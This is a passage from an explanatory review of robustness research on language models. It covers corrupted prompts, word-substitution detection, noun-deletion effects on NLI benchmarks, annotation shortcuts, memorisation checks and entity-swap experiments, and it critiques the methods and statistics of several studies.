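Measuring this similarity requires the undamaged prompt, which a deployed system doesn't have. Garg and Beck therefore trained linear probes to predict failure from the corrupted prompt alone, using the hidden state at its final position after the first layer. The probes' mean AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Flagging the 10 percent of prompts that the probe rated riskiest caught 2.6 times as many failures as random flagging would. If a model fails on 250 of 1,000 prompts, flagging 100 at random would catch about 25 of the failures, while using the probe to choose the 100 would catch about 65 and miss the other 185. The probe could help a system decide which prompts to check first, but an unflagged prompt could still easily fail.

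The AUC of 0.78 combines all the corruption rates, so much of the probe's success may come from estimating how badly damaged a prompt is. Garg and Beck recognise this problem and avoid it in their cosine analysis of the small models, where they compared prompts with the same corruption rate and still found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.95. The pooled figure is much weaker as evidence about recovery than as support for a practical warning system, where detecting severe damage is useful in itself.

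The probe may also recognise difficult questions. Each question appeared at several corruption rates. Cross-validation repeatedly trained the probe on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, but the description of this procedure doesn't mention keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split. If the probe trained on one version and was tested on another, it could have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong.

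### Training on corrupted text

Garg and Beck also trained the 10-layer model further on sequences with some numbers set to zero, using the original numbers as the correct answers. Before this training, test accuracy fell to 50 percent at a corruption rate of 40 percent. After training with half the numbers corrupted, it fell to that level only at a rate of 90 percent, and accuracy on intact sequences barely changed, from 99.9 to 99.7 percent. Heavier corruption in training lowered accuracy on intact sequences more, to 92.2 percent at a rate of 70 percent and to 60.0 percent at a rate of 90 percent.

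The jump from 40 to 90 percent applies only to this small model and its number sequences. Even with 90 percent of a 100-number sequence gone, ten numbers remain, including the last. Their values and positions are often enough to work out the rule. Few English passages repeat their content this much.

Llama-3-8B also became more robust after similar training on damaged text. The improvement was clearest on factual questions, and no single corruption rate was best for every task. These gains suggest that the model made some of its original errors because the input was unfamiliar, as in O'Connor and Andreas's experiments with distant context. The model may also have improved at the tasks themselves or learned to rely more on the answer choices.

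All the training examples taught the models to give the original answer despite the damage. Chen and colleagues found that similar training made BERT more likely to miss changes that did affect the answer. Garg and Beck's tests contain only corruptions that leave the correct answer unchanged, so they can't show whether their models also became more likely to miss changes that affect it.

### Whether models report altered text

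In Garg and Beck's pretrained models, a probe could distinguish clean from corrupted prompts almost perfectly, even in the first layer, but this doesn't show whether the models would mention the damage. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested that with 19 open-weight models. Whenever a model produced "the" in an answer, a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model answered 100 factual questions with 101 different substitutes.

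For every model, the average loss over the eight tokens after a swap was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an unaltered answer, equivalent to a 6 to 72 percent increase in perplexity. Part of the increase may have nothing to do with the swap, because Cetoli compared these tokens with the average for a whole unaltered answer, and the word after "the" is often a noun that is harder to predict than most other words.

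Three of the 19 models also judged the replies, classifying each by majority vote. The share of replies that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1 to 46 percent across models, with no clear relation to model size. Between 62 and 97 percent of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word, although some of these still contained the right answer. After a swap to "canoe", Gemma 4 31B gave Australia's capital as "canoeberra", then corrected it to Canberra.

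In fewer than 0.1 percent of replies, the model stated that a word had been substituted. When models did comment on the altered text, they usually attributed it to a typing error, a joke or the user's question. These explanations were false, but the models had little evidence for the true one because a substituted word looks much like an ordinary slip. The program also kept replacing "the" in the models' comments, which made a clear explanation harder to write.

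Cetoli used only models that fit on a single 48 GB graphics processor, some of them compressed to fit, and didn't turn on special reasoning modes. The results may not carry over to larger models, or to damage in a user's prompt. For the models he tested, though, a response that didn't mention damage was poor evidence that the text was intact.

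## Why some benchmark scores survive word deletion

A model can answer a question correctly even with words deleted because the answer was already easy to guess. The best-studied case is natural language inference (NLI), where models kept much of their accuracy after researchers deleted every noun from the sentence pairs.

### Three ways to delete the nouns

Talman and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on BERT in 2021. In 2022, Talman and colleagues extended them to RoBERTa and to eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. They deleted one word class at a time in three set-ups:

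- Test data only: the model trains on ordinary text and then labels damaged text.
- Training data only: the model trains on damaged text and then labels ordinary text.
- Both: the model trains on damaged text and then labels text with the same damage.

The table shows accuracy on MNLI, with retention (R, the share of above-chance performance kept) in brackets.

| Nouns deleted from | BERT | RoBERTa |
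|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| Training data only | 80.7% (94%) | 85.6% (96%) |
| Test data only | 69.8% (72%) | 72.8% (72%) |
| Both | 73.4% (79%) | 77.5% (81%) |

The high scores after training on text without nouns are the easiest to explain. The test sentences are intact, and both models had already learned about nouns from ordinary text before they were trained on any NLI pairs, so they only had to learn the task from the damaged pairs.

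Removing nouns from both the training and test sets is similar to O'Connor and Andreas's retraining, because the model trains on the damaged text. Doing so recovered about a quarter of the 13.9 points that BERT had lost. Talman and colleagues took the smaller loss as a sign that the model relied even more on accidental patterns in the data, but familiarity with the damaged text would explain it just as well.

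Another test kept only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which removes nearly all the function words. BERT's R was 76 percent when only the test data were reduced this way and 85 percent when both the training and test data were. The remaining adverbs would normally include "not".

Neither paper tested how well people can label the damaged pairs, but some pairs still contain clues to the label. BERT correctly labelled the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" as a contradiction, and a person could guess this too, because "not all" conflicts with "every single". But BERT also correctly chose "entailment" for the premise "The, or Where the?" and the hypothesis "The of saving", where it is hard to see what clue a reader could use.

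Scores on other GLUE tasks held up for more ordinary reasons. Deleting nouns from the test data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy only from 94.6 to 87.3 percent on SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A review that calls a film an "awful study" still contains "awful" after the deletion, which is a good reason to classify it as negative.

On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 88.7 to 82.4 percent. This loss is larger than it looks, because about 68 percent of the test pairs are paraphrases and a program that always answered "paraphrase" would get those right. RoBERTa kept about 69 percent of its lead over that baseline.

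### Memorised items and shortcuts

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give two possible explanations for the high NLI scores. The model may have memorised the test items during training and still recognise them after the deletion, or the remaining words may contain a shortcut to the label.

If scores survive because of memorisation, deletion should reduce accuracy less on items whose text appears in the training data than on other items, including newly written ones. If they survive because of shortcuts, accuracy should fall least on items a model can label from the hypothesis alone, even if those items are new. That advantage should disappear when the deletion removes the words the model uses as cues.

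Researchers had known about such cues since 2018, when *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues) traced them to the way people wrote the datasets. Paid online workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate something in it. To contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

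Gururangan and colleagues tested how much these habits revealed about the labels by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0 percent of the hypotheses correctly on SNLI, an older dataset based on photo captions, and 53.9 percent on MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35 percent. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction, vague words such as "animal" were signs of entailment, and added purposes or causes were signs of a neutral label.

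The problem extends beyond these two datasets. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found that a model given only the hypothesis clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. Some cues are also extremely reliable. In the data examined by *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction.

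Deleting items with obvious cues doesn't solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will then appear mostly in neutral and entailment items, which creates a new cue.

Annotators for ANLI were asked to write hypotheses that a strong model would label wrongly, which discourages obvious cues. In the 2021 experiments, RoBERTa's accuracy on the first part of ANLI fell from 73.8 to 43.7 percent without nouns, which gives an R of about 26 percent.

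### Large language models on MNLI and ANLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiments with eight large language models, without any additional training on the tasks. The table shows R when all nouns are missing from the test data, with RoBERTa for comparison. ANLI figures are averages over its three parts.

| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
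| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |

All systems that answer without reasoning first kept 36 to 72 percent on MNLI and 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Size made little difference. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and although the larger one was 10 points more accurate on intact ANLI items, they kept nearly the same share on MNLI. Prompts with five worked examples without nouns did no better than prompts with five intact examples, so the models didn't learn to cope with missing nouns from a few demonstrations.

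Some of the apparent loss came from answer bias. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 percent of the MNLI items, up from 52 percent on intact text. Because of that bias, centring the scores more than doubled its R. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 were scored on raw answers because their label scores weren't available, so their figures may be too low, including Mistral's 36 percent, the lowest in the MNLI range.

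Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers, kept only 1.1 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI, the lowest ratio of any system tested. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI, but their table shows Mistral Large 3 keeping 36 percent on MNLI and 23 percent on ANLI, a ratio of about 1.6. The Grok result comes from one reasoning model and the first 400 items of each task, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

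The gap between the datasets could also arise because different kinds of words carry the information needed to answer. Many ANLI questions are about Wikipedia passages, where an answer can depend on a name or a date. When numerals were deleted, the four open-weight models kept 96 to 98 percent of their performance on MNLI but 65 to 71 percent on ANLI. Deleting adverbs did more harm on MNLI, where the models kept 73 to 77 percent, than on ANLI, where they kept 82 to 84 percent. A model that used no shortcuts might therefore still lose more on ANLI when nouns are deleted, because ANLI's questions depend on them more.

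### Looking for memorised items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways.

1. They hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. On tasks with paired sentences, it was right 43 to 70 percent of the time, but mostly because it could copy the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the figure fell to 23 to 35 percent, and MNLI did not stand out.
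2. They measured how likely a model found the most surprising words in each item, since text it has seen before should contain fewer surprises. OLMo 3 32B found the first two parts of ANLI the most familiar. Qwen3.8-27B showed no similar pattern.
3. They searched for runs of 13 consecutive words in the training text of OLMo 2, an earlier model, because no index of OLMo 3's text was available yet. They found 72 and 71 percent of the premises from the first two parts of ANLI but only 21 percent of those from MNLI. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared.

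The training text evidently contained many of the Wikipedia passages that ANLI used as premises, but few complete test items. Scores on the dataset with the more familiar text survived word deletion less well, which is the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation.

They also checked whether results differed between the items whose premises they had found and the rest. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and types of damage, 7 had a 95 percent confidence interval that excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about 4. The differences went in both directions and averaged −0.8 points, so there was no sign that familiar text helped.

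These searches can miss paraphrased or reformatted copies of a dataset. Finding a premise also doesn't mean that the model was trained on the accompanying hypothesis and label, which it would need to memorise the answer.

### Splitting MNLI by its hypotheses

To test the shortcut explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on MNLI hypotheses alone. It labelled 54.3 percent of the test items correctly. They called those items easy and the rest hard, as Gururangan and colleagues had done, and compared how much accuracy the language models lost on each group.

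Removing the nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's score by 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones. The difference was 4.0 points for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the words were shuffled, the differences for the OLMo models were 10.2 and 6.7 points. These results fit the shortcut explanation, since a "not" in the hypothesis remains after either change.

When only nouns and verbs remained, the three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items than on the hard ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute this reversal to the loss of cue words such as "not", "no" and "never". But the models also started with higher scores on the easy items. OLMo 3 32B started at 93.6 percent on the easy items and 87.4 percent on the hard ones. If its accuracy had fallen to the same level on both, it would have lost 6.2 points more on the easy items, which is a larger reversal than the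 one they found. The larger loss therefore doesn't show that the easy items had become harder than the hard ones.

The four commercially hosted models didn't show the pattern either. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were removed, the reverse of what the shortcut explanation predicts. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference under any condition, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed one only when the whole premise was removed. These models may use cues that the simple classifier can't detect, such as the number of words the two sentences share. They may also have memorised parts of MNLI, but nobody outside the companies knows what they were trained on.

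### New items that no model had seen

The most direct test used 368 new items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took the premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and discarded any sentence that shared a 13-word run with OLMo's training text. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which weren't among the models tested, wrote hypotheses in two styles. For the MNLI style, they followed MNLI's original instructions and were given examples from its training data. For the cue-free style, their instructions prohibited the best-known giveaways, including negation in contradictions.

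After volunteers checked the items, 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free ones remained. The other 52 items paired sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles. The table gives R for the two written styles.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
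| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

With nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their score on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57 percent). They also kept more on the MNLI-style items than on MNLI itself. If the MNLI scores had survived because the models had memorised the items, the models should have kept less of their score on the new items.

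On the MNLI-style items, the models' scores fell 11 to 28 points less after word deletion when the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled the item correctly. The difference was statistically reliable for seven of the eight models. The hosted models, including Grok, showed this effect here but not on MNLI, so they can evidently use cues in the hypothesis alone.

The differences between the two styles are less certain for individual models. With so few items, a rough calculation gives each model's difference a margin of error of about 15 points or slightly more. Only the differences for Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models are clearly larger than that. The difference was in the same direction for all eight models, but they answered the same items, so a few unusual items could have shifted several models' results in that direction.

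### What the deleted "not" did

When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed in all seven models tested, which kept 42 to 59 percent on the MNLI-style items and 62 to 74 percent on the cue-free ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the reversal to the deletion of function words that had served as cues. Negation words appeared in 39 percent of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones.

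The word "not" can be a cue to the answer, but it is also part of the sentence's meaning. Deleting it can turn a contradiction into an entailment. A model that reads the remaining words correctly is then scored as wrong under the original answer key.

If about a third of the MNLI-style items are contradictions, contradictions with a negation word make up roughly 13 percent of the set. Changed answers could therefore lower R by as much as 20 points. The gaps between the two styles under this deletion were 12 to 26 points, so outdated labels could account for much of the reversal even if the models used no shortcut. This problem affects the result for missing nouns less, because deleting nouns leaves "not" in place.

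The deletion also removes adjectives and all other adverbs. Keeping adjectives and adverbs and deleting only the remaining word classes raised the four open-weight models' R on MNLI from 30–38 percent to 68–77 percent. Deleting only determiners, a class that includes "no", left R at 91–92 percent or slightly more. Most of the drop therefore came from losing adjectives and adverbs, including "not", and little came from losing words like "the".

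A cleaner experiment would delete only the negation words, have people relabel the altered pairs, and compare the model's answers on pairs whose label changed with its answers on pairs whose label stayed the same. If the model answered "contradiction" only when "not" was present, regardless of the correct label, it would be using the word as a shortcut.

The new items have other weaknesses. None of the volunteers who labelled them was a native English speaker, and most items had only one annotator. The volunteers agreed with the intended label 85.6 percent of the time, and the researchers kept only items with full agreement. This filtering probably helps explain why the models scored 93 to 100 percent on the intact versions. Cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so the styles differ in more than their cues. The researchers used one prompt template for each task, and a different wording could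 change the absolute scores.

Testing a model on new items also can't show where it learned its shortcuts. It may have learned from copies of MNLI in its training data that "not" usually means contradiction, without memorizing any particular item. It may equally have learned from ordinary text that people often use "not" to reject what someone else has said.

### Questions a model can answer without the passage

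Background knowledge can also keep scores high. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis studied this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test that supplies extracts from research papers as evidence. They damaged only the extracts. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the wording of the questions contained no obvious shortcut.

The models tended to answer "yes" whenever the evidence was poor, and nearly all the accuracy they lost was on questions whose correct answer was "no". Performance was therefore measured by AUC, which is not affected by a constant preference for one answer.

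On BioASQ, the five models in the main comparison kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance AUC when given no evidence. On MNLI, they kept only 26 to 51 percent without the premise. The models could probably answer many BioASQ questions from what they learned in training, just as someone who knows that insulin lowers blood sugar doesn't need a research paper to confirm it.

When only the nouns and verbs of the evidence were kept, the models retained 83 to 96 percent of their performance, compared with 38 to 47 percent on MNLI. They would have achieved most of that without the evidence, so a better measure is how much the damaged extracts improved on the score for the question alone. For four of the models, this gain was 51 to 73 percent of the gain from the intact extracts. For GPT-4o it was 23 percent, with a very wide confidence interval because even the intact extracts had added so little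 to its score.

The models might have memorised the BioASQ questions rather than learned the biology. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this with factual questions that asked for a name or term. Without evidence, the models performed similarly on older questions and on questions published after the models' reported training cut-offs, which fits general biomedical knowledge better than memorised answers.

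### Checking a dataset for shortcuts

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend publishing a hypothesis-only analysis alongside any robustness result on an NLI dataset. How researchers run this analysis matters. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two Gemma-based models had F1 scores of 21 to 29 percent from the hypothesis alone. This is below the 33.3 percent expected from random guessing, so the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple cues.

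A low F1 on hypotheses alone is weak evidence that they contain no cues to the label. Without a premise, "neutral" is a sensible answer to almost any hypothesis. If the three labels are equally common and F1 is averaged over them, a model that always predicts "neutral" scores about 17 percent, even if the hypotheses contain many cues it never learned to use. A classifier trained on the dataset's hypotheses, like the one Gururangan and colleagues built, would be much more likely to find those cues.

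## Swapping named entities

Models answered many of the BioASQ questions without any evidence because they had learned the biology in training. Researchers can partly control this background knowledge by swapping entities. If they rename every entity in a text, the model's stored facts no longer apply. If they change only the answer, the stored fact contradicts the text, and the reply shows which one the model followed.

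| Design | Text | Who wrote the book? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*, which appeared in 1859. Darwin, the author, was 50 at the time. | Darwin |
| Consistent renaming | Edwin Marlow wrote *On the Habits of Tides*, which appeared in 1859. Marlow, the author, was 50 at the time. | Marlow |
| Answer replacement | Alfred Wallace wrote *On the Origin of Species*, which appeared in 1859. Wallace, the author, was 50 at the time. | Wallace, by the text |
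| Partial swap | Alfred Wallace wrote *On the Origin of Species*, which appeared in 1859. Darwin, the author, was 50 at the time. | The text contradicts itself |

After consistent renaming, the question must also use the new title. The answer to "Who wrote the book?" becomes the author's new name, but the answer to "How old was the author?" is still 50.

A researcher may make a partial swap on purpose to see how a model handles a contradiction, but partial swaps also happen by accident when a program misses a mention. Even the complete replacement in the table keeps a detail that fits Darwin but not the real Wallace, who was 36 in 1859.

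### Making a swap

Most automatic swaps follow roughly the same steps:

1. **Find the entity.** A program called a named-entity recogniser marks the names in a passage and labels each as a person, place and so on. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, also used an entity linker, which matches a name to its entry in the public database Wikidata. The entry lists the entity's aliases.
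2. **Find every mention.** "Charles Darwin" may come back as "Darwin" or "Darwin's". Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, replaced first names and surnames as separate units, so a surname on its own changes too.
3. **Pick a substitute.** It usually has the same type as the original. Researchers can also choose it by popularity, for example by how many people view its Wikipedia page each month, or make it deliberately rare.
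4. **Repair whatever depends on the name.** If a woman replaces Darwin, every "he" has to become "she". Yan and colleagues avoided most of this work by replacing male first names with male ones and female with female. Other names may depend on the changed one. When Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, renamed Toronto as Metrovale, the University of Toronto had to become the University of Metrovale.
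5. **Read a sample.** Someone checks that the text still makes sense and still supports the intended answer.

Longpre and colleagues made four kinds of substitution and graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind themselves. In their illustration, the passage says that Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven.

| Substitution | Example | Grammatical in context | Reader picked the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
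| None | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Alias: another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Popularity: same type, chosen by page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Corpus: same type, from another answer in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap: deliberately the wrong type | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |

In almost one in five corpus swaps, a person reading the passage did not pick out the new answer. Readers also missed the original answer in nearly one in ten intact passages, so swapping explains only about half of the misses on swapped passages. A model shouldn't be expected to score 100 percent on this data.

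### A swap that goes wrong

One question asks what lies east of the Jordan River, and the original answer is the country Jordan. After the swap, the passage read "The His Airness River is a 251-kilometre long river".

"His Airness" is a nickname for the basketball player Michael Jordan. The entity linker had apparently mistaken the country for the player, so the program inserted one of the player's aliases. The program also replaced "Jordan" in the name of the river, a different entity, so this sentence no longer mentioned the Jordan River, which the question still asked about.

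The intended answer was now "His Airness", which no sensible reader would give. The model answered "al-qurnah", which the scorer counted as neither the original nor the substitute. A program could catch many such cases by rejecting any item where the answer is part of a longer name and checking that the names in the question still occur in the passage.

### Renaming in reading comprehension

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT to answer questions by selecting a span of words from a passage. They then renamed the answer throughout the passage, the question and the answer key. They took the new names from other answers in the same test set, databases of real names, or a random string generator. The table shows how often BERT selected exactly the right words.

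| New names | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 64.4% | 60.0% | 69.5% | 73.4% |
| From the same test set | 78.7% | 62.0% | 56.8% | 53.6% | 59.0% |
| From databases | 78.8% | 62.1% | 54.9% | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| Random strings | 76.9% | 59.0% | 49.5% | 23.6% | 25.4% |

Swapping in other real names barely hurt performance on the first three datasets. People marked the answer in each passage of these datasets, so the passage normally contains the evidence. SearchQA and TriviaQA were assembled automatically, on the assumption that a web page containing the answer's name also answers the question. But a page may mention the novelist Jack Higgins without saying that he is British. A model that has learned this fact can still pick him as the British author, but after he is renamed, nothing on the page identifies him as the answer.

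Yan and colleagues interpret the drop as a lack of robustness, because models trained on such data learn to rely on particular names. That probably explains part of the drop. But if the passage never contained the evidence, a careful person would fail on the renamed version too, and the researchers gave no human baseline. The small drops on the first three datasets are better evidence of how well the models read, since those questions can still be answered after the names are changed.

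Drawing replacement names from different sources separates two causes of the lower scores. Names from the same test set are familiar but belong to other entities, so the model can't rely on what it knows about the original entity. With these names, BERT's score on TriviaQA fell by 14.4 points. Names from databases are also less familiar, and with them the score fell by another 8.6 points. SpanBERT, whose training hides runs of words instead of single tokens, handled unfamiliar names better. With random strings it still scored 51.9 percent on TriviaQA, about twice BERT's score. Making the models larger didn't reduce the losses much.

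The origin of the names also mattered. BERT scored 54.6 percent on TriviaQA with people's names from the United States, but 44.8 percent with romanised Chinese names. For SpanBERT the difference was only 3.9 points. A test that takes all its substitute names from American records will therefore underestimate the effect of renaming.

Renaming places lowered scores the most. On TriviaQA, it reduced BERT's score by 36.3 points, compared with 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. The researchers point out that the training data contained far fewer distinct place names. The drop may also have occurred because they renamed only the answer, so a passage about France that still mentions Paris could become one about Iceland with Paris as its capital. This contradicts a known fact, although the researchers weren't trying to create a conflict.

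### Renaming in arithmetic problems

Names should matter even less in arithmetic, where the answer is a number. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths problems from the popular GSM8K test into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, changing only names (of people, places, foods and currencies), only numbers, or both.

When researchers changed only the names, the models' original accuracy was close to the middle of their scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered the scores and spread them more widely. The 2024 models therefore handled new names fairly well on average, but the researchers were concerned that scores varied at all, since a pupil who understands a problem can solve it whatever names it uses.

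The variation is real, because the models always chose the most probable next word. If a model gets a problem right with one name and wrong with another, the name made the difference. But the size of the spread is no sign of a systematic weakness. When both names and numbers changed, the best and worst of 50 sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. A model that made mistakes at random on a fifth of the problems would have a standard deviation of 4 points on sets of 100, and the best and worst of 50 scores would typically be about 18 points apart.

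Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models on the versions with both changes. Their statistical model accounted for the difficulty that each original problem shares with its 50 versions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and for four of those eight models the change was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for this.

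The remaining 12 models may still have got slightly worse. The comparison uses 100 original problems, too few to detect a small drop reliably. Długosz and colleagues also left out the versions that changed only names, so their results weaken the case against the models' reasoning but provide little evidence about the effect of changing names.

### Parallel worlds

Gu and colleagues avoid accidental conflicts by renaming the entities in a whole collection of documents together. They begin with a network of facts from Wikidata, give invented names to its people, places and organisations, and change the dates. A language model writes documents from the altered facts, and a program then makes a second copy with the real names restored.

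The result is two collections of 6,290 documents with the same sentences and the same links between pages. In one, Geoffrey Hinton works at the University of Toronto, and in the other, someone called Caleb Ardent works at the University of Metrovale. General knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals employ doctors, helps equally in both collections, while knowledge about Hinton helps only in the first.

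The researchers define the knowledge advantage gap as

KA = performance with real names − performance with invented names

They tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2-Thinking, on 1,200 questions that require two to four facts from different documents. An example is "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" Without documents, the models had an F1 of about 20 with real names and almost zero with invented ones. The difference comes from facts the models had learned in training, and the near-zero score confirms that they could not infer the answers from the invented names.

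Giving the models a search tool did not eliminate the gap. When they searched once before answering, scores rose in both worlds, but the gap grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they alternated between searching and reasoning, the gap was 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller, respectively, than without documents.

In another condition, the models received ten documents, including all the necessary ones and some irrelevant ones. They did at least as well with invented names as with real ones, so the gap in the search conditions comes mostly from finding the documents, not from understanding them. The search tool, which used GPT-5-mini to index the collections, found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented. A model can sometimes make up for a missing document about Vancouver from memory, but not for one about an invented city.

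This is much better than BERT's results on TriviaQA, but most of the difference may come from the data. The ten documents always contained the evidence, but TriviaQA's web pages often didn't. SQuAD is a fairer comparison, and BERT had already lost only 2 or 3 points there with real names.

The second task was to get from one page to another by clicking links. When the models could see only the links, the gap between real and invented names was about 30 points for GPT-5-mini and about 20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Letting them read every page they visited reduced the gap by 9.3 and 7.0 points, respectively, but did not close it. With real names, a model trying to reach the page on the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and probably links to pages about Brussels. It could not have inferred this from the invented name for Ghent.

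In the real-name world, GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one entity it had not yet encountered in 48 percent of its steps when it saw only links, and in 35 percent when it could read the pages. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure fell from 60 to 15 percent. In this task, scores with real names greatly overstate how well a model would navigate an unfamiliar collection, such as a company's internal documents.

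### Replacing the answer

In one example, Longpre and colleagues ask a model whom the United States fought in the First World War. They alter the accompanying passage so that the United States declares war on Taiwan, but the model still answers "Germany".

Their main measure is the memorisation ratio:

M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions when given the intact passages. After the swap, it gives the original answer to 20, the substitute to 50 and other answers to 30. M is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 29 percent.

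The ratio leaves out the other 30 answers. A model that gave 2 original answers, 5 substitutes and 93 unrelated answers would have the same M, so any report of M should include the share of other answers.

Answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute were common in the experiments. The main model was a version of T5, a transformer that writes its answer freely, fine-tuned on Natural Questions. Given passages with a corpus swap, it rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time. The version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the original answer up to 75 percent of the time.

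In a sample of 40 other answers to corpus swaps, nearly half were not in the passage. One passage was altered to say that the restaurant name "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird". Some of the remaining answers were right in substance but failed because the scorer required an exact match.

Longpre and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, which can only select words from the passage. Its memorisation ratio was close to zero, as expected, because the swap had removed the original answer from the text. After the swap, it selected something other than the substitute on at least 15 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

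A low ratio can also mean that the model never had a stored answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes this point about a version of the ratio that keeps the question and entity fixed and varies only the passage. Longpre and colleagues checked that the model answered the original question correctly, but they included the unaltered passage, so the answer may have come from there. To establish that a model has a stored answer, a researcher has to ask the question without the passage.

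### Model size and training passages

The memorisation ratio was much higher on familiar questions. For T5 trained on Natural Questions, it was 29.5 percent on the training questions and 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. The conflict was thus mainly with answers the model had learned during fine-tuning, not with its general knowledge from earlier training.

Larger models had higher ratios. M rose from below 15 percent for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50 percent for the largest (11 billion), both on the training questions and on test questions that shared answers with them. The obvious explanation is that a larger model can store more answers, but it may also be better at detecting that an altered passage makes no sense. The ratios aren't entirely comparable, because each covers only the questions that model first answered correctly,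 and these differ from model to model.

The training passages also affected M. A search program had supplied one passage for each training question, and some of these passages didn't contain the answer. The model could still do well on those questions by memorising the answers. M rose when the researchers trained the model on lower-ranked, less relevant passages, and fell when they used only passages that contained the answer.

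*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found much lower ratios with the model FiD, which reads many passages at once. When FiD was trained on several passages per question, M stayed below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and 8.5 percent on TriviaQA. The high ratios for T5 therefore reflect its training on a single, often unhelpful passage as much as they reflect language models in general.

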